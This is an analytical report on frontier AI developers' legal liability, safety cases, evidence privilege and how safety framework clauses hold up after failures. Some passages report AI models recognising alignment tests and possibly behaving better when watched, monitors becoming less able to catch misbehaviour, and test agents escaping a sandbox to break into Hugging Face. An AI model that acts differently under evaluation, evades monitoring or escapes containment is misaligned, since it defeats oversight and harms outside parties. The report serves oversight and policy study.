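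Its scope is good because it covers all the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an unreleased one that was slightly more capable overall than the best released model. The argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop some kinds of harm. Anthropic also lists ways in which it could be wrong. But several claims are hard to disprove because they use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". A judge would want to know which test result would have made Anthropic change its rating from "low" to "moderate".

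Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) challenged the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's outside assessment, published in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited abilities will weaken as models improve, so the conclusion should not be applied to a stronger model without new evidence.

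Another weakness of the evidence from tests is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a limitation the company lists. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

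If a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials, this would normally rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of misbehaviour above about 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and would have behaved well whenever it suspected one, only the other 40 trials are informative, and they rule out only rates above about 7 percent.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Trials may also represent real work quite well if the model is equally suspicious in both. An investigator should therefore compare how often the model suspects a test in trials and in ordinary use, and check whether its behaviour changes when it does.

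A safety case that relies on monitoring also needs frequent revision. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. If a monitor fails in 2027, a test from July 2026 will be poor evidence that the developer could still rely on that monitor.

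### What a published criticism changes

After the October review, Anthropic can no longer say it did not know that outside experts doubted its methods. It saw the review before publication and had the right to veto or redact it, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing. Other developers that use similar methods also have less of an excuse, because they could have read the criticism.

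An earlier criticism matters more after a failure if it closely matches what went wrong. A general warning that methods may miss misalignment does not identify the monitor that will fail. The reviewers also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a monitor later failed in the same way as one of those examples, that example would be much more damaging to Anthropic than the general warning.

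Anthropic could use the same review in its defence, since the reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming the conclusion. However, the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's precautions were adequate.

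Repeated criticism is harder to dismiss. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to update it. In November, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone judging a decision made in August could use the May criticism but not the November one. Because both concern automated research, they would also be of little use in a case about misalignment.

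Criticism should not count against a developer merely because the developer sought it out, and the same applies to near misses it reported. The judge should focus on how the developer responded, especially whether it fixed the problem or gave good reasons at the time for not doing so.

### Whether AI is too poorly understood

Engineers understand burning fuel far better than anyone understands a frontier model, so a safety case for a model might seem to mean very little. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to do well on that benchmark. She thinks it is premature to talk about auditing companies' safety claims when companies seldom make claims that anyone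 could cleanly verify or falsify.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines frameworks from five developers, dating from 2023 to 2025. None stated an acceptable level of residual risk, provided for estimating probabilities, or dealt adequately with tests that miss a dangerous ability. Some of these frameworks have since changed. Collman and colleagues still see a use for risk assessment, but argue that it should show high uncertainty where understanding is poor.

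The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so the case fails if nobody understands the system well enough. The developer then has to restrict or delay the model, or explain why it went ahead without an adequate case. A judge can assess that decision even if nobody can calculate the true risk.

Some of the most useful claims also require little understanding of the model. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests could have included the claim that agents could not reach other machines through the shared service, which engineers can check without knowing what the agents want. The responders' findings on 27 June would have shown that this claim was false, and a rule to stop testing when a claim failed would have ended the tests before the break-in began.

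The objection is much stronger for claims about a model's goals, because a model, unlike an aircraft, might behave better when it is being inspected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An investigator should therefore give little weight to a developer's confidence that its model was well behaved, and much more to how tightly the developer restricted the model's access in case it was not.

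## Deciding how much risk analysis to put in writing

An investigator can test a safety case only if the developer wrote one, and a developer may reasonably worry about how a written analysis will look after an accident. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had written a note on 6 July that put the chance of an escape at 1 percent, the likely damage at $100 million and the cost of a longer pause at $2 million, and recommended restarting the tests. If the estimates were sound, the Hand formula would support the recommendation. But after the break-in, the note would also prove that OpenAI had considered an escape, estimated its cost in dollars and restarted the tests.

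A written risk analysis matters most as evidence when a claimant seeks punitive damages. In California, these can be justified by malice, which includes conscious disregard of other people's safety. The claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. That requires showing that the company was aware of the danger, and a written analysis may supply that proof.

### The Ford Pinto

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) made companies afraid of such documents. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

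The 1973 Ford memo that people associate with the Pinto compared $137 million for safer fuel systems with $49.5 million for the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles they would prevent. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote it for the federal safety regulator, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, not just Pintos, and did not deal with rear-end collisions. The value of $200,000 per life came from the regulator. Ford had also been selling the Pinto for about three years by then, so the memo can't explain the design. But *Mother Jones* made the memo famous in 1977, and most people who have heard of the case believe it shows Ford calculated that it would be cheaper to let Pinto owners burn than to fix the car.

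The *Grimshaw* jury never saw this memo, but it did see evidence that Ford's own crash tests had shown the fuel tank was vulnerable at around 20 miles per hour, and that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected it at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Another Ford document had recommended delaying some fuel-tank protection to save $20.9 million. The appeals court upheld the punitive damages and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

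*Grimshaw* therefore shows that cost estimates can hurt a company in court. But Ford's main problem was that it knew about a serious danger and a cheap remedy but did not use the remedy. Its engineers could have testified to that without any memo, and one former executive did.

A 1973 General Motors memo is a clearer example of a damaging memo. In it, engineer Edward Ivey multiplied 500 deaths a year from fuel fires by $200,000 per life and divided by 41 million GM vehicles, to get about $2.40 per vehicle. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw the memo in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $1.09 billion.

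### Viscusi's mock jurors

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi, who also co-wrote the railway study, tested whether jurors punish companies for this kind of analysis. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car maker. In one set of versions, a faulty electrical system caused fires that killed four people a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million a year, or $4 million per life saved, and the company kept the old design.

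In some versions the company had not analysed the choice. In others it had compared the cost of the safer design with the value of the lives it would save. It valued each life at either $800,000, the amount courts had awarded each family, or $3 million, a figure from the federal regulator. The benefits came to $3.2 million at the first value and $12 million at the second, both less than the cost of the safer design.

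Participants treated the company more harshly if it had done the analysis. They also awarded higher punitive damages against the company that valued a life at $3 million than against the one that used $800,000, even though the higher value gave safety more weight. Viscusi thought the $3 million figure had acted as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it. Jurors who want to teach a company a lesson may think the penalty has to exceed the amount it was prepared to lose.

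The result is awkward because the company had made roughly the comparison that the Hand formula requires. But participants read a short summary and decided alone, without hearing an expert explain why regulators make the same calculation. More importantly for a developer, the company in these cases never adopted the safer design. The experiment shows that jurors may punish a company for analysing a danger and leaving it in place, but it did not test how they would treat a company that fixed most of the dangers it analysed and was sued over one it had not fixed.

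### Why liability may discourage investigation

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Test results can help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew about the risk. A developer that finds something worrying also has a reason not to study it further or tell anyone. He accepts that the same records can show reasonable care, but they also give the claimant's lawyers more to attack.

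Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because no comparable regime exists and because most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. If they stop investigating, hardly anyone else can take over. New state laws and the EU's AI Act have weakened his first point, though most of the American requirements concern disclosure rather than the quality of testing.

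In his example, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or let customers use the model only through the developer's servers. The servers would keep logs, which a victim of a cyberattack could use to show that the attacker had used this model. Published weights might leave no such record, so liability gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might find the release itself careless.

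The argument is plausible, but Ramakrishnan offers little direct evidence on how much AI developers hold back. Developers also have reasons to investigate that are unrelated to lawsuits. A model that deletes customers' files is bad for business, and many of their staff joined because they worry about the risks of AI.

### Whether silence is safer

Negligence law covers dangers that a company should have known about, so a developer can't escape liability just by avoiding tests. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by an insulation worker who developed asbestosis and cancer, a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. A frontier developer that ran no containment tests would have trouble explaining why, particularly if its competitors ran them.

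Ignorance of a danger offers a developer some protection against punitive damages, but only if the ignorance is real. Even if nobody wrote a formal analysis, staff chat messages about the danger, or an employee's memory of raising it with a manager, can be evidence that the developer knew. There would then be proof that the developer knew about the danger, but no record of why it went ahead.

Frontier developers also have less freedom to stay silent than Ford did. They have published frameworks that commit them to assessing risks, and SB 53 requires the largest ones to follow those frameworks and report some of the results. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, goes further. Large developers will need a yearly independent third-party audit from 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts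 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and the act sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. An auditor who can't find a risk analysis that the developer promised in its framework will presumably report that. Injured people can't sue under the act, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes, but they might use a critical audit as evidence in a negligence case.

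A developer can satisfy many of these duties with general language and no numbers, but a careful developer that does so gives up its most useful defence, a dated estimate that was reasonable at the time. Writing the analysis is usually the better choice for a company that is prepared to act on it, but it is dangerous to commission frank analyses and then ignore them.

### What evidence law protects

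American evidence law mainly protects repairs and legal advice, and gives very little protection to ordinary safety analysis.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a precaution taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise companies might delay precautions for fear of appearing to admit fault. The claimant can still use the precaution for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that it was feasible if the company disputes that. For example, if a developer testifies that live monitoring was impossible in July, the claimant may respond with evidence that the developer introduced it in August.

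The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July came before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the rule would not exclude evidence of them in a case about that attack. Many courts also hold that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it, as a federal appeals court did in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992). Publishing a frank account of an accident is therefore riskier than quietly fixing the cause. California's rule is narrower, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability.

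**Legal privilege.** Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but that it does not cover the underlying facts. An engineer who told a lawyer about the alert of 27 June would still have to answer questions about the alert. A separate rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation, though a court can order disclosure of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it.

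An investigation after an accident may be protected by attorney-client privilege. A federal appeals court accepted in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) that legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes of an investigation. A risk assessment that engineers prepare before every release usually won't be protected, even if they send a copy to a lawyer.

Developers may overlook that privilege also limits their own defense. If a developer wants to use its risk analysis to prove that it took care, it has to let the claimant read the analysis. In *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court explained that an employer can't defend itself by pointing to the quality of its investigation and then keep the investigation secret.

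Some American courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which protects candid internal reviews, starting with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), which covered the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. The privilege would help a frontier developer, but it is too weak to rely on. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews before an accident, reasoning that companies have many other incentives to conduct them. A state appeals court held in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) that California does not recognise the privilege.

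### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation deals with the problem by separating the people who learn from mistakes from the people who punish them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and was the person's first in five years.

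Federal law similarly separates crash investigations from lawsuits. Claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, though they can generally use its staff's factual reports. Investigators can therefore state a probable cause without deciding who pays, and victims can still sue using other evidence.

AI developers could benefit from a system like NASA's for reporting near misses, but it would be difficult to copy. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so any one report is hard to trace to the pilot who wrote it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report came from. NASA's system also mostly protects individuals from their regulator, whereas a developer would want protection for the company against the people it injured. And aviation can be lenient about reported mistakes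 because airlines must also meet detailed safety rules, which frontier developers mostly don't have. A reasonable version for AI would protect the report itself but let claimants prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

### Proposals to change the incentive

Other proposals would change who judges a developer's precautions, or make the judgment unnecessary.

| Proposal | Who would judge the precautions | When | Status in early December 2026 |
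|---|---|---|---|
| Private certification | A private body authorised by the government | Before any harm | Academic proposal from 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | A court, but only for recklessness or worse, and for whether the developer published and followed its plan | After the harm | Sent back to committee in May, its last recorded action |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Federal evaluators and private auditors, then courts | Before release, every year, and after severe harm | Company proposal from June |
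| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators, a federal court if the government wants to block a model, and state courts in injury cases | Periodically, in an emergency, and after harm | Draft that Anthropic is revising |
| Strict liability model bill | Nobody, as far as compensation is concerned | Not applicable | Model text published in July |

**Private certification.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies, which would check that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. They would then have a good reason to show the certifier their worst test results, since those results would no longer help anyone sue over misuse.

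Several bodies would compete for developers' business and could do so by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this. Even a diligent certifier might miss a new danger, and the victims would then bear the loss. The protection would probably not have helped OpenAI in July, because no customer misused anything.

**Illinois SB 3444** would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would qualify if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

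The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests and safeguards, but those would not have to be adequate. A developer could also qualify by producing a similar protocol and agreeing to be bound by the EU's code, though the text does not explicitly require it to then comply with the code. The threshold also has a perverse effect, because a careless developer whose model killed 99 people could be liable to all their families, while one whose model killed 100 might owe nothing.

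The bill missed several committee deadlines before the state Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues had already advised legislatures to be careful about letting regulatory compliance block injury claims. Rules can fall behind a fast-moving technology, and a company can influence one regulator more easily than it can influence courts in many states.

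In its 2 June blueprint, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that includes liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, meaning no general rule that protects a company for meeting stated conditions. This is quite different from the bill it had supported in Illinois, though the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint states the liability rule as a single principle and never defines "severe risk".

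A federal agency would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. Auditors would check each year whether developers followed their own frameworks. Khan worries that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal tests exist. A court judging a failure in that period might have very little to compare the developer's conduct with.

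Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require independent evaluators to assess developers periodically. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent catastrophic risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

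*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the government or the evaluators.

The draft bill would not give developers a safe harbour from injury claims. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said the draft preserves state common law on liability. A critical evaluation could therefore later become evidence against the developer, which gives the developer another reason to choose an undemanding evaluator. Cimino also said Anthropic would revise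 the wording on overriding state laws.

The main bill already before Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Two Republican representatives and a Democrat backed it when it appeared on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It also requires independent audits, and Hashim considers it stronger than Anthropic's draft because evaluators would need licences. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the autumn, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

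*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies.

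Strict liability would make it pointless to hide evidence of carelessness to avoid paying compensation. But the bill leaves negligence claims in place, so a damaging memo could still affect punitive damages. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability gives developers an even stronger reason to avoid evidence that their model caused the harm, because victims would mainly have to prove causation.

He also thinks strict liability works badly when the harm would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns follow from his figures.

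| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost plus expected damages | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic program because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer more reason to choose a better program, since it could avoid liability entirely by taking reasonable care. His figures only partly support this. If a court accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, that program would cost the developer a total of $50 million, less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic program. But under the Hand formula, reasonable care would require the comprehensive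 program, because its extra $150 million prevents another $800 million of expected harm. A developer interested only in money would still choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. For harms this large, a regulator would have to require the better program in advance.

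## Writing a safety framework that holds up under later review

As long as regulators require so little in advance, a developer writes most of the rules that others will judge it by after a failure. Whoever drafts its safety framework has to decide what to promise, and how precisely, before anyone knows what will go wrong.

A breach of a precise promise is easy to prove, even if it did no harm. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) called for new evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) lists the times the company fell short of that policy, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. The company thought the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. A large developer that missed such a deadline in the framework SB 53 requires could owe a penalty.

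A vague promise is poor evidence of care because it is hard to break, and it can still mislead people. After OpenAI described its test environment as isolated, the Iowa Attorney General and colleagues wrote that the company had failed to confirm this, and added, "It was not." Readers take words like "isolated" and "secure" as statements of fact. Even so, a heading in OpenAI's August technical report states that its hacking tests "were conducted in a secure environment".

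A company controls what its staff do but not the results, so a drafter can avoid much of this trouble by stating precisely what staff will do and when, and by making only modest claims about results.

### What the framework covers

A framework should cover released models and at least those internal runs in which a model can execute code or use a network. The July break-in came from an internal test, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems before release. The case for covering only released models is that they reach the most people, while researchers run thousands of small experiments, and every extra promise takes staff time and might be broken.

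The drafter then has to decide when the framework applies to an internal model. Under the current RSP, Anthropic must include an internal model in its risk reports once it has determined that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed. If Anthropic never made that determination, it would not have broken the rule, and after a failure the parties would argue about why it never made it.

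METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text that developers can adapt, relies more on events to trigger evaluations. The developer runs a quick evaluation before giving a model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations, and whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. An investigator can check most of these triggers against dated records. METR wrote that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

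After a failure, a vague scope like OpenAI's "in some cases internally" leaves the parties disputing whether the framework applied at all.

### Thresholds

A threshold can be a number or a description. In the August 2025 version of METR's sample, a model reaches a cyberattack threshold when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider could check whether a model had reached that threshold, but a developer can tune a model to stay just under the number, and the tests used to measure it go out of date.

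Thresholds defined by descriptions last longer but leave more room for dispute. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. The company clarified the definition in April 2026, revised it in July and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of an index that grades developers, had criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for not explaining how the company defined its thresholds.

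What the developer does when the tests are inconclusive probably matters more. OpenAI handled this in two different ways in 2026. In February, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused it of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, and it then applied its strictest security rules to it.

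The August approach delays some models that would have been harmless, but it is much easier to defend. If Astra later caused harm, the dispute would be about whether the stronger safeguards were good enough. A developer that had waited for proof of danger would have to explain why it treated the model as safe while it was still unsure, and the accident would look like proof of the danger.

### Binding promises and aims

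In May 2025 Anthropic still described its RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI notes, the original version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace.

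Safety staff can cite a binding promise when they argue for an expensive safeguard. But a company misleads people if it makes a promise it would drop under pressure from competitors. Anthropic was right to withdraw a promise it no longer expected to keep, though the public now has less to hold it to.

Binding procedures can fill part of the gap. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations. A week-long monitor failure does not itself breach the policy, but leaving it out of the next report could. This requirement is weakened because Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy.

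If a framework has too many binding details, a review after a failure will find a long list of trivial breaches, and a serious one is easy to miss among them. A framework that only states aims leaves the developer with almost nothing to show reviewers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes the related argument that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

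### Who may stop work, and the default if nobody decides

Most frameworks give the final decision to senior people. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that a committee of OpenAI's board may reverse a decision. It also found one framework that left release decisions to a leadership team without making clear who was on it, and another with no identified oversight body.

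These arrangements suit a release decision that takes weeks, but they don't help an engineer who sees something odd on a Saturday. Senior people know more about the consequences of stopping, but they are slower to reach and may not understand the alert. It is probably best to let any responder stop a test and to require a named senior person to restart it, because a needless stop usually delays work by only a few hours, while a restart that nobody signed off on is very hard to explain later.

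The framework also needs a default response to unresolved warnings. Suppose a six-hour pause costs $10,000 and would prevent an escape that does $100 million of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the warning precedes an escape is above one in 10,000. The argument against pausing is that false alarms are common. If there are 40 alerts a month and staff cannot quickly explain four of them, pausing by default would cost $40,000 a month. The drafter should find out the real alert rate before writing the rule, because staff who find the rule unbearable will start calling every alert false.

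If the default is to continue, the record after a failure may show that somebody noticed the problem but no one acted on it. OpenAI's record for 27 June shows something close to this.

### Exceptions and changes

A framework should allow exceptions but keep them narrow, because having none encourages staff to break the rules quietly and broad ones leave the framework with little meaning. A hacking test with safeguards switched off is often a justified exception. Each exception should have an approver, a reason, an end date and a compensating control (a substitute for the missing safeguard). In 2024 Anthropic planned to use vetting as such a control before relaxing safeguards for outside partners. For a hacking test, the obvious substitutes are tighter isolation and live monitoring.

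Exceptions for competition need particular care. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. A court could check whether OpenAI had met those conditions, whereas an exception without them would mainly be evidence of a commercial motive.

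Changes to the framework raise similar problems. Anthropic publishes each new version of the RSP, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with justifications, within 30 days of making them. That appears to satisfy SB 53, but outsiders may spend up to a month reading rules that no longer apply. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense in a fast-moving field, provided the developer keeps every version and its dates.

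Weakening a commitment shortly before a release looks bad even when the reason is good. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats its stronger security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic explained that the dangers the standard addressed did not warrant protection against such people. That may well be correct, but after a theft by an employee almost everyone would look at the dates before the explanation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar problem. It is dated 15 April, the day before OpenAI released the models o3 and o4-mini, and it no longer tracks persuasion as a category of severe risk.

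One remedy is to hold a model to the version of the framework in force when its safety testing began. If that version contains a mistake, the developer can approve an exception for the model and record why. This is slower, but it makes it harder to claim that the developer changed the standard to fit the model.

### Outside review and residual risk

A developer that promises outside review gives up some secrecy and some control over timing, and may receive criticism that claimants will quote. A developer that only reserves the right to ask for a review avoids these drawbacks, but will have less evidence after a failure that its measures were adequate.

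Anthropic's policy falls between the two. The company aims for regular public reviews, but the policy requires it to complete one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model past the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check excludes "substantive outcomes", so it could establish that Anthropic held the required meetings but not that its monitoring worked.

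Drafters can also test their own text against published grading criteria before releasing it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes seven: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment (whether the people who must carry out the framework are able to), transparency and external scrutiny. After a failure, a good grade is weak evidence that the developer's measures were adequate, since graders mostly read documents and can't watch staff at work. A bad grade on the part that later failed is stronger evidence that they were inadequate, because the developer had been warned.

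It is better to state what could still happen, how likely it is over what period, who accepted the risk and when that acceptance expires than to promise that residual risk will stay "acceptable". After an accident that word helps nobody, because the victims will say that the result was plainly unacceptable and the developer will say that it was describing the risk beforehand. The period matters because a 2 percent chance of an escape each month comes to about 22 percent over a year. Critics can attack a specific number, and the developer may have little basis for one. In that case it should publish a range and explain how it chose that range.

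### How current clauses might read after a failure

As Samadi describes it, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with early-warning tests, then assesses the risk before and after safeguards, and ends with a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk. An investigator could look for a dated document at each stage. In September 2025 the company extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that might greatly speed up AI research. The clause quoted below comes from an earlier version of the framework, 2.0.

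| Clause | Source | How it might read after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic) | OpenAI | Once an agent has reached the internet, a claimant will call this untrue. OpenAI could answer that "restricted" does not mean blocked and that a default allows exceptions. |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | OpenAI | OpenAI can't break it, and it is no evidence that any outsider looked. |
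| "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Anthropic, on its safety roadmap | Missing a goal is not a breach. Lowering one because the company could not reach it would look bad, since Anthropic undertakes to try to avoid that. |
| "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Anthropic, on delaying highly capable models | The dispute would be about what executives believed, so their messages about competitors would become important evidence. |
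| "will review and approve response plans" | Google DeepMind, quoted by Future of Life Institute | Somebody had to approve the plan. The clause offers three councils as examples and joins them with "and/or", so it may be impossible to tell which one. |

OpenAI's framework also promises "27/7/365 incident response capabilities". The typo is harmless, but an opposing lawyer would use it to suggest that nobody had read the document carefully.

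### Keeping the legal document apart from the voluntary policy

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety frameworks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and Anthropic offers it for compliance with SB 53. Anthropic's RSP remains voluntary. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

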